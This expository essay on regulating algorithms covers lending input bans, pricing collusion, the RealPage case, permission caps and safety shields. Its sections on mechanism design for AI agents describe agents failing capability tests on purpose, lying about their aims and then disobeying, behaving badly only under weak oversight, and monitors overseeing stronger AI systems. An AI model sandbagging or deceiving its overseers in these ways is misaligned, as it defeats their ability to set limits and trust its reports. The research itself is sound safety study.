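Gillis tested input bans using an unusually detailed dataset from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which has more than 40 variables on about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990. The dataset doesn't show which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis simulated the defaults, estimating each borrower's probability of default from a statistical model of lenders' approval decisions, fitted without race. These probabilities were scaled to match published default rates. Gillis then trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict default using data on 2,000 borrowers. The trained model was applied to a further sample of 2,000, as a lender would do when setting interest rates.

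The random forest predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white applicants, even though race was not an input. Race also had no direct effect on the simulated defaults, so the gap came through the other inputs. Because the defaults are simulated, the exercise can show how a ban might fail but not how large racial gaps are in real lending.

Gillis used a program to predict the forbidden inputs from the permitted ones, to find out how much the permitted ones reveal. Its accuracy is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing has an accuracy of 0.5 and perfect prediction has an accuracy of 1. The program's accuracy was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for whether the applicant was married. Most of its inputs were traditional ones, such as debts and income,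 so a lender with shopping or social-media records could probably make more accurate predictions.

Gillis concludes that the ordinary loan data identify Black borrowers more accurately than zip codes, which lawyers often treat as the standard proxy for race. The article's text gives zip codes the higher of the two scores, 0.86 against 0.79, but this contradicts both the conclusion and the description of the accompanying graph, so the labels are probably swapped.

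Gillis then removed race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it. The gap between the median predictions for white and minority borrowers shrank but did not disappear. It shrank partly because a program with fewer inputs distinguishes less between borrowers of any kind.

It is also hard to say which variables a ban on proxies should cover. Banning everything correlated with race would rule out most of what lenders have always used, including income. A narrower ban, on variables that predict default only because they correlate with race, may not even include zip codes, since local house prices affect whether people repay their mortgages.

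### When exclusion widens the gap

Withholding race can increase the difference between groups when the same fact means different things in each group. Gillis shows this in a separate simulation where ability is distributed equally across groups but minority applicants face discrimination in college admissions. The lender can't observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead.

For example, suppose the two groups are equal in size and half of each has high ability. High-ability borrowers default 5% of the time and low-ability borrowers 15%, so the true average default rate is 10% in both groups. In the majority group, 80% of high-ability people and 20% of low-ability people attend college. Discrimination halves these rates for the minority group, to 40% and 10%.

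| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share attending college | 50% | 25% |
| Predicted default with college, with or without race as an input | 7% | 7% |
| Predicted default without college, race withheld | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Predicted default without college, race included | 13% | 11% |
| Average prediction, race withheld | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Average prediction, race included | 10% | 10% |

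If the lender doesn't know applicants' race, it treats the lack of a degree as an equally bad sign for all of them. Knowing race lets it allow for able minority applicants whom colleges turned away, and the gap in average predictions between groups disappears. Gillis doesn't claim that including race always narrows the gap, and including a characteristic that itself predicts default may well widen it. It is hard to know which will happen without running the program, and using race to narrow a gap may itself be illegal.

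### Approved lists

A regulator could instead list the inputs that a program may use and forbid all others. This would exclude unlisted proxies that nobody has thought of, but the approved inputs can still act as proxies, as the mortgage data show.

When Gillis limited the random forest to a short list of mostly traditional variables, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and loan terms, its predictions became less accurate and bunched more closely around the average. Less accurate predictions can hurt the people that the rule is meant to protect. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be in this position. A lender limited to credit scores has to turn such applicants away, while one that can see their rent payments might accept them. In 2019, the federal Consumer Financial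 Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported the results of an analysis by Upstart, an algorithmic lender, in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

Some scholars would allow an input only if it passes a statistical test. In one version, the regulator splits a variable into the part that predicts creditworthiness and the rest, and excludes the variable if the rest correlates with a protected characteristic. Gillis thinks even traditional inputs would probably fail this test, which might leave lenders unable to vary their prices at all.

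### Testing outcomes

Gillis argues that regulators should examine what a program does with its inputs. The lender would choose the inputs and train the program, and the regulator would then run it on hypothetical borrowers and compare the resulting prices. A regulator can do this before the lender makes a single loan, which was impossible when loan officers settled the terms in person. Keeping the hypothetical borrowers secret would make it harder for a lender to tune its program to them. In the grocery-shop example, such a test would immediately reveal the approval rates of 90% and 10%, even if no one had suspected the shop.

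Different prices don't by themselves show discrimination, since borrowers also differ in ways that lenders may legitimately consider. Gillis suggests asking whether borrowers who are alike in the relevant ways get the same price, and whether the new program widens or narrows the price gap the old method produced.

The first comparison depends on which differences between borrowers the regulator treats as relevant. If the regulator controls for income, debt and credit score, most of a gap may disappear, even though past discrimination may have affected all three. If it controls for nothing, it may blame a lender for differences in risk that the lender did not cause. Gillis accepts that this is a moral choice that statistics can't settle. Choosing what to control for is like choosing a list of approved inputs, except that a lender could still use other inputs, such as rent payments, as long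 as they didn't create large gaps between similar borrowers.

Comparing a program with older methods avoids that choice but can set a low standard, because the older methods were often unfair. Gillis therefore suggests raising the baseline over time. The result also depends on the test borrowers, who may differ from the people who apply. And the regulator has to know each test borrower's race, which the lender's program may not use.

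A more basic objection is that the law should require a fair procedure, not particular results. On this view, a lender that ignores race has done its duty, whatever prices it ends up charging. Gillis's evidence weakens this objection, because a program that reconstructs a forbidden characteristic hasn't really ignored it. The evidence doesn't refute the objection, though, since people can reasonably disagree about whether using income amounts to using race.

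### Outcome tests in US credit law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination or the direct use of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate impact is the closest thing in US law to an outcome test, although Gillis notes that showing a statistical disparity is only the first step in such a case. The plaintiff must also identify the policy that caused the disparity, and the lender can defend that policy as a business necessity.

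Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included this "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the test's removal. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

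The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that in August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

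US lenders still face some outcome tests. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders remain subject to disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act, and that the rule leaves state laws unchanged. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit.

The courts may also reject the CFPB's rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd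 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the rule.

For loans outside housing, federal regulators have therefore moved back towards asking which inputs a lender used and what it intended. Gillis's simulation suggests that regulators will often be unable to tell this from a list of inputs when the lender uses a machine-learned program.

### What a regulator with limited insight should inspect

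A regulator that wants to look beyond the inputs may find the program too complicated to understand, or the lender may be entitled to keep it secret. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats this as a delegation problem, like the earlier example in which a regulator lets a better-informed subject choose a number. The lender knows how to predict default, but its aims differ somewhat from the regulator's. Unlike in that example, the regulator sees only a simple summary of how the program's scores vary with a few chosen variables, and it can set limits on that summary.

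The regulator could avoid the problem by allowing only programs simple enough to describe in full. Blattner and colleagues prove that this can be the best policy only when the regulator's ideal program is easier to describe simply than the difference between that program and the lender's. This usually means the two sides disagree a lot, or a simple program predicts almost as well as a complex one. In other cases, the regulator does better by allowing a complex program and limiting its summary.

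It then has to choose the variables in the summary. Standard tools, which Blattner and colleagues call *agnostic explainers*, pick the variables that best explain the program's scores on average. A *targeted explainer* picks those most closely related to the disagreement between regulator and lender. If the regulator is worried about racial gaps, these are the variables that differ most between racial groups, even if they have little effect on most people's scores. For example, income and existing debt might account for nearly all the variation in a lender's scores, while a small adjustment for neighbourhood type causes most of the racial gap. A summary based on income and debt could miss that adjustment.

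To test the idea, Blattner and colleagues trained a complex scoring program on the credit-bureau records of more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 variables. They measured how much more often it approved non-minority applicants than minority ones.

| Regulation | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 |
| Simple program only | 3.5 |
| Complex program, agnostic explainer | 0.9 |
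| Complex program, targeted explainer | close to 0 |

The simple program also predicted default much worse, while the complex program remained a good predictor under either explainer. In this case, requiring full transparency was worse for both the lender and the regulator. Blattner and colleagues got similar results for a regulator that wanted scores to stay accurate in a recession. For this regulator, the targeted explainer used variables linked to changes in repayment when the economy worsens.

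This method requires the regulator to know what it is worried about. A summary designed to detect racial gaps may reveal nothing about whether a lender takes too much risk. The lender can also still vary anything the summary leaves out, so the regulator does well only if a few variables capture most of their disagreement.

### Before training, before deployment and after

Regulators also have to decide when to intervene. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. The check can come later than the governed stage, but not earlier.

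| What the rule governs | Example | When a regulator can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices before training | The program may not use race | Before training, before deployment or after deployment |
| The trained program | The program must pass a test on hypothetical borrowers | Before deployment or after deployment |
| Results in use | Approval rates may not differ by more than a set amount | After deployment |

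An input ban is cheap and clear, but the regulator has to write it before anyone knows what the program will learn from the data. Checking compliance early makes sense when merely holding the data is dangerous, as with fingerprints or other biometric records that someone might steal. Otherwise, a regulator can save money by looking for forbidden inputs only after a program has produced a suspicious gap in outcomes.

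Rules about results can fail to distinguish careful lenders from reckless ones, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose a regulator fines any lender whose default rate exceeds 8%. A careful lender might have a rate of 5% in a normal year and 10% in a recession, while a reckless one has 7% and 20%. Both would pass in a normal year and be fined in a recession. Testing the lenders' algorithms in advance on the same simulated recession would show the difference.

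Gillis and colleagues therefore see the most promise in rules that apply to the trained program before the lender uses it. Regulators can rarely examine human decision-makers this way, since nobody can write down a loan officer's judgment and run it on 2,000 test cases. Disparate-impact law already takes a similar approach. A gap in results triggers the case, but the outcome usually depends on whether the firm had a good reason for designing its policy as it did.

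Such tests can be expensive, because the regulator may need the training data and staff who understand the program. A regulator with little money may do better to investigate after harm occurs, provided the harm is not too serious or widespread by then. Testing in advance also works less well when a firm keeps retraining its program, because development and use become harder to separate.

### RealPage

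Input bans can also aim to stop competitors' private information from being pooled. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave the software private data about their leases and that it used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. A landlord can see a competitor's advertised rent, but not always the discounts. If the competitor advertises $2,000 a month and quietly gives new tenants a free month, the rent averages about $1,833 a month over a year. Software that has the signed leases can take such discounts into account, and landlords who know how far their competitors have cut rents have less need to cut their own.

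In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, which needed the approval of a federal court in North Carolina. Its main limits on information are these:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and may not train them on active leases.
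- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage may not run market surveys to collect competitively sensitive information, or discuss trends based on non-public data at its meetings about the software.

The settlement also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance, and RealPage would have to cooperate with the department's case against landlords that used the software.

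Under the age limit, a model can still learn from year-old leases how tenants generally respond to higher rents, but those leases reveal less about what nearby landlords charge now. The geographic limit makes it harder for a model to store local information from the leases and apply it later. Neither limit covers competitors' public prices, which the software may still use.

Some states have gone further. A New York law signed in October 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that analyses data collected from several landlords and recommends rents or other terms. The law does not exempt public data, and RealPage challenged it in court as a restriction on speech. California's Assembly Bill 325, signed the same month, covers pricing software in every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and it bans coercing a business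 into adopting the algorithm's prices. Its definition of a shared algorithm also covers any competitor data, public or private.

### High prices from public data

The settlement would do little about programs that can reach high prices without private data. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could do this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller used a separate program, and the programs could not communicate. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices using only the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round.

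The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an entry for every combination of previous prices and possible next price, 3,375 entries in all. An entry estimated the long-run profit from choosing that next price after those previous prices. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random, and it updated the entry based on the resulting profit. It started with no information about its customers or its competitor.

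Each item cost 1 to supply. Fully competitive sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would have charged about 1.92. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would have made.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both gradually returned to their earlier high prices. The first seller lost more in those later rounds than it gained from the initial cut, so the programs had learned something that works like a threat. Each could carry it out using only the other's visible prices, which makes public prices an unmanaged channel in the sense used for the lamp and the thermostat.

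There is some evidence of the same effect outside simulations. German petrol stations must report price changes to a public database as they make them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing patterns. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. The researchers couldn't observe the software directly, so they couldn't establish whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

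### Replies to the experiments

Critics first objected that Q-learning is slow. The simulated programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a landlord who changed rents daily would need centuries to match that. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) raised this objection and also questioned whether the programs had learned to collude in any meaningful sense. Sellers could shorten the learning period by training their programs in simulation first, but they would then face real competitors that behaved differently.

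Language models have weakened the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave models a similar market's recent history and written instructions to pursue long-run profit, and had them set prices. Agents built on GPT-4 reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes to the instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, changed the prices substantially.

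Another reply is that the high prices come from poor learning. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that programs can settle on such prices because they stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), showed that programs often kept prices high when they learned only from the prices they charged, but that prices moved much closer to competitive levels when the programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices.

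These replies count against the idea that any pair of pricing programs will collude, but the concern about public data remains, because tenants pay the same rent whether the software has learned to retaliate against price cuts or has failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The replies also suggest that a regulator could influence prices through the design of the learning method, without withholding any data.

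Hiding the public prices would be a poor solution in any case, because tenants use them to find cheaper flats. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking the seller's behaviour instead. An auditor would use the seller's own records to estimate whether it could have made noticeably more money by consistently charging a different price in the same circumstances. A seller that keeps its price high when undercutting would have earned more fails the test. The test applies the idea of regret from the work on persuasion to prices. The auditor doesn't need to know which data the program used or how it works, but the seller has to try enough different prices for its records to show what the alternatives would have earned.

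## Limiting what the subject's outputs can do

An outcome test can show that a program makes unacceptable decisions, but the regulator still has to stop them. One way is to rule out certain actions in advance. The subject then uses its own knowledge to choose among the remaining actions, which form its *permission set*. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the sender influences what the receiver knows but doesn't restrict its options.

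### The best cap

Suppose a shop's ordering program can predict exactly how many crates the shop will sell tomorrow. The owner knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The owner wants the order to match sales, but the program's designers penalised it heavily for empty shelves, so it aims to order 20 more crates than the shop will sell.

Let θ be tomorrow's sales and a the order, both in hundreds of crates, and let b be the program's bias, here 0.2. The owner's loss is (a − θ)², and the program tries to minimise (a − θ − b)². This is the earlier delegation example, where the owner's average loss was b², or 0.04, when the program had full freedom, and 0.083 with the best fixed action.

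Now suppose the owner forbids orders above c. The program orders θ + b if the cap allows it, and otherwise orders c. The cap therefore binds when θ is above c − b. For caps between b and 1, the owner's expected loss is

L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ,

where the integral runs from c − b to 1. It equals b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3, so the slope of the loss is

dL/dc = b² − (1 − c)².

The slope is zero at c = 1 − b, which is the best cap for any bias below ½. With this cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³. For a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.029.

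A cap of 80 crates limits the program's order on days when the shop will sell more than 60. Sales on those days average 80, so 80 is also the best single order for them. The capped order is off by at most 20 crates, and the average squared error on those days falls from 0.04 to about 0.013. On quieter days the program still orders 20 crates too many, but its orders rise and fall with sales, unlike a fixed order. A minimum order wouldn't help, because this program never orders too little unless the cap forces it to.

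| Bias | Loss with no limit | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with fixed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, the owner would do better to ignore the program than to give it full freedom, but capping it is much better than either. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the program hits the cap every day, so the order never changes. The cap also makes the shop run out of stock on its busiest days. If empty shelves hurt the owner more than leftover crates do, squared error is the wrong measure and the best cap is higher.

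### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

The owner needs to know the program's bias to choose this cap. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same model to study AI agents whose aims and abilities the regulator doesn't know.

Suppose half of all ordering programs have no bias and half have a bias of 0.4, and the owner can't tell them apart. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.72, and its expected loss is 0.044. An owner who could tell them apart would leave the unbiased programs uncapped and cap the others at 0.6, for an average loss of 0.037. Having the programs report their bias doesn't help, because a biased program can get a looser cap by reporting that it has none. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if every agent can make every possible report, and the biases aren't too large, no menu of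 permission sets does better than one common cap.

Testing an agent's ability sometimes works better, because an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Suppose weak programs can order at most 80 crates, strong ones can order any number, and the owner tests each program before setting its cap.

If the strong programs are the unbiased ones, the owner can remove the cap for programs that pass and set it at 60 crates for those that fail. The weak, biased programs would benefit from a looser cap but can't pass, and the strong ones gain nothing by failing. The owner's loss is 0.037, the same as if the owner knew the biases.

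If the strong programs are biased, the owner would like to cap them at 60 and let the weak ones order up to 80. But a strong program could then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. The owner's best option is to cap every program at about 72, so the test is useless for setting permissions.

Bergemann and colleagues show that this holds more generally. To give agents no reason to fail a test deliberately, a cap based on the score must never tighten as the score rises. When more capable agents are less biased, the ideal caps already meet this condition. When more capable agents are more biased, the ideal caps may fall as ability rises, and testing does no better than the best single cap for everyone. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the regulator can still loosen the cap for the most capable agents but has to give some of those in the middle the same cap. The regulator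 therefore needs to know how bias varies with ability, which may be harder to find out than bias or ability alone.

### Honesty and obedience together

When a regulator sets a limit according to a report or a test score, the subject can misrepresent itself, and it can then ignore what the regulator tells it to do. Checking for each separately isn't enough.

Suppose again that strong programs have a bias of 0.4 and weak ones have none. The owner caps strong programs at 60 crates and weak ones at 80, and instructs the weak ones to match sales as closely as they can. Each kind of program will comply if it has reported its strength accurately. The table gives a strong program's average loss by its own standard.

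| What the strong program does | Its average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Admits its strength and orders up to 60 | 0.171 |
| Pretends to be weak and follows the instruction | 0.179 |
| Pretends to be weak and orders what it likes, up to 80 | 0.072 |

A program gains a lot by lying if it also disobeys the instruction it then receives. An owner who assumes that a dishonest program will still follow instructions would miss this and conclude that it gains nothing by lying. Bergemann and colleagues call this combination a double deviation, and they require a mechanism to rule it out. The obedience condition from Bayesian persuasion only rules out disobeying the instruction, because the receiver there doesn't report anything first.

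Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or discard systems they catch misbehaving, the systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak will remain in use. This can happen without the agent reasoning about it.

### Letting a monitor set the limit

A regulator may have to rely on a monitor that can detect a subject's bias, such as a weaker AI system that reads a stronger one's reasoning. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the stronger system has a bias of either 0.3 or zero. The monitor can detect which, but is itself biased toward actions that are 0.1 too high.

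If the monitor can only approve the system or replace its action with 0.5, it approves both the biased and the unbiased system, and the human loses 0.09 if the system is biased and nothing otherwise. A monitor that can choose any set of permitted actions caps the biased system's actions, which cuts the human's loss to 0.063. But it also forbids the unbiased system from taking actions below 0.2, because the monitor itself prefers higher actions, and the human loses about 0.003 as a result. A monitor that can choose the system's rewards gets exactly the actions it prefers, so the human loses 0.01 with either system.

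A more flexible limit mainly helps whoever sets it. The best power for the human to give the monitor depends on how common the bias is. Simple approval is best if 5% of systems are biased, choosing permission sets is slightly better than the alternatives at 10%, and choosing rewards is best at 20%.

### Permissions that change over time

The regulator in these examples sets permissions once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act over many periods. In the model, an agent can choose only actions that it is both able and authorised to take. The regulator commits in advance to a rule that sets each period's authorisation based on the public record, which includes earlier reports, permissions and results.

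Under such a rule, future permissions can motivate present behaviour. In one of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single future deployment, and each agent's chance of getting it is ½ plus μ times its lead in current performance, where μ is a constant. If each agent values deployment at B and gives the future a weight of δ, both choose a performance of δBμ. Because they perform equally, each still has an even chance of deployment, but the regulator gets better work from both without paying for it.

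The same incentive can make a test less informative. Suppose the test measures a dangerous ability, so a high score makes deployment less likely. The agent loses something now by deliberately underperforming, but improves its chances of deployment later. In Tian's model, the agent underperforms in proportion to how often the regulator uses the score. If an agent with an ability of 1 scores 0.6 when the regulator always uses the result, it scores 0.8 when the regulator uses it half the time, and 1 when the regulator never does. The test is equally accurate in all three cases. A regulator therefore has to choose between informative scores and permissions that depend heavily on them.

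Tian also gives a reason to start with tight permissions and loosen them. An agent that knows more than the regulator about how much it values control can demand a better deal in return for honesty. Giving the agent less control reduces what the regulator loses to this advantage. In the model, the restriction imposed for this reason shrinks by a constant factor each period, because the agent's initial knowledge predicts its current situation less and less well. If the factor is 0.8, only 11% of the restriction remains after ten periods. The restriction shrinks with time and not as a reward for a good record, so this differs from the argument that a system should earn trust. The agent's total control needn't rise steadily, since its circumstances change and other constraints may apply.

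### Shields for learning controllers

A single cap is too crude for a controller that acts every second. Opening an inlet valve is safe when a tank is half empty but not when it is nearly full, so the set of permitted actions has to change with the situation.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the *shield*, an idea from software verification, to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The shield is a separate program that keeps the learner from taking unsafe actions. It needs no information about how the learner works.

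The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, but starts without information on how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Engineers know that up to 1 litre per second flows out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

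The shield's designers turn this knowledge into a game. Each second, the controller chooses a valve position and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst flows that the model allows. A computer then works out the safe actions before learning starts:

1. It marks every state that breaks a rule, such as an overflowing tank.
2. It marks every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
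3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, it permits the actions that can't lead to a marked state.

A state here includes the water level, the valve's position and how long the valve has been in that position. The full game for the tank has 602 states.

The resulting shield doesn't let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94, it would have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve could open again. Between these limits, the learner can look for the cheapest way to run the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment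 that fits the model.

Many environments are too uncertain for any action to be completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields that use probabilities to decide which actions to permit. The risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is below a threshold, such as a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky action.

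### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

A pre-shield needs a learning program that can accept a changing list of options. A post-shield also works with a controller whose policy is fixed, and the controller needs no information about the shield. But someone has to decide what will replace a blocked action. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action that the learner rates highest. Suppose a delivery robot tries to turn left into traffic. Braking keeps it safe but may leave it stuck, while its highest-rated safe action might be to go round the block.

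Correction can also teach the learner the wrong behaviour. Suppose the learner selects "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. If the learner records the resulting reward under "open", and keeping the valve closed saved energy, it will learn to favour opening the valve at 95 litres. Nothing will correct this error while the shield is in place, but the tank may overflow if someone removes the shield.

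The learner could instead receive a penalty whenever the shield overrides it. This discourages unsafe choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the final policy will avoid them all. They conclude that a post-shield has to stay in place after training under either method. They base this on how the learning rule works, not on measurements of how often trained controllers become dependent on the shield. A pre-shield probably creates a similar problem, since a learner that has never tried an unsafe action can't have learned from experience that it is bad.

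### When the model is wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If a burst of pressure pushed 3 litres per second into the tank, a valve that opened at 93 litres could let in 9 more before it closed, and the tank would overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller in their game, so the shield is not designed to handle it. Engineers could, however, set an alarm to detect such behaviour, which would show that the model is wrong.

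Building the model takes skill, which Pranger and Könighofer name as one of the main reasons few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. Designers usually include only the features that matter for safety, and they must write a function that converts each observation into a state of this simplified model. An error in that function can make the shield apply a correct rule in a situation it wasn't meant for. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the models automatically, but only for a family of small grid worlds.

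Designers can also estimate the model from data, which creates a different risk. If an action caused no accidents in 10 trials, the simplest estimate of its accident rate is zero. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from zero to 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the top of the interval is about 0.4%. A shield that uses the simple estimate treats the action as perfectly safe in both cases.

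Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields that use the whole interval and assume the worst probabilities within it. They compared these *robust* shields with shields built on simple estimates and shields given the true probabilities. They tested them on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They varied the data from 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them would contain the true probabilities.

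| Shield | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities | met the required level | high |
| Simple estimates | often fell short with small or moderate samples | often high |
| Robust | met the required level whenever a shield could be built | low with few samples, close to the first shield's with many |

With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level of safety, as happened in the version of Pacman with slippery movement. This is inconvenient for a designer, but it makes the shortage of data clear. The simple estimates still produced a shield in the same situation, with no indication of how little evidence supported it.

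Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, with three training runs per setting, so the experiment can't detect small differences. The proof behind the robust shields matters more than these measurements. The method also needs many samples of dangerous actions, which the researchers drew from a simulator. If the simulator differs from the real environment, more samples reduce the shield's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error in its model.

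### Harm from permitted steps

A limit on each action doesn't necessarily limit what the actions add up to. If the shop owner's cap applies to each order, the program can order 80 crates in the morning and 40 in the afternoon. The owner has to cap the day's total and make sure the program can't buy from a second supplier whose orders nobody counts.

Physical systems have the same problem. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff. Each metre of the approach is harmless, but at some point the car can no longer stop in time. A rule that forbids only driving over the edge would act too late. Marking states backward solves this because it also marks the positions and speeds from which the car can't avoid the edge.

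Small risks can still add up under a probabilistic shield. The risk calculation Pranger and Könighofer describe assumes that the controller will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but a learner seeking reward may keep taking risks. If it takes twenty independent 5% risks, the chance of at least one violation is 64%, even though the shield allowed every step.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this with a *violation budget*, which records how much risk the controller may still take during the rest of the run. Suppose the budget starts at 5% and the controller takes an action with a 2% chance of immediate failure. If nothing goes wrong, about 3.1% of the budget remains, so the controller can no longer take a 5% risk. The limit depends on what the controller has already done, so an action allowed early in a run may be forbidden later.

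A budget works for harms that the designers have listed and can express as states of the model. It is harder to list every harmful combination of ordinary office tasks. A program with permission to read customer records and send email can email the records to a stranger. Forbidding either action would also stop legitimate work, so a useful limit on the email has to depend on where its contents came from.

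## Tracking which inputs may influence which outputs

A limit on outputs can depend on where data came from if each piece of data carries that information. In *information-flow control*, a program labels each piece of data with how secret it is or who supplied it. When the program combines data, it also combines the labels, and an output takes effect only if its label allows it. A cap on a shop's orders, by contrast, applies regardless of the data behind them.

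### Labels and how they combine

The standard mathematical treatment comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, starts with a set of security classes, a rule ⊕ for combining them, and a relation →, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. If a program computes b from a₁, …, aₙ, the flow is secure only if

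class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a set of record types, so there are eight classes, from the empty set to all three types. A letter that draws on someone's medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}. A program may store it in a file of that class or of {medical, financial, criminal}, but not in a file of class {medical}.

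These classes form a *lattice*, which means in part that any two classes have a single lowest class that information from both may enter. The relation is also transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Checking each step is therefore enough to secure the whole sequence. Without transitivity, a program could move information from A to C through B even if the rules forbade moving it there directly.

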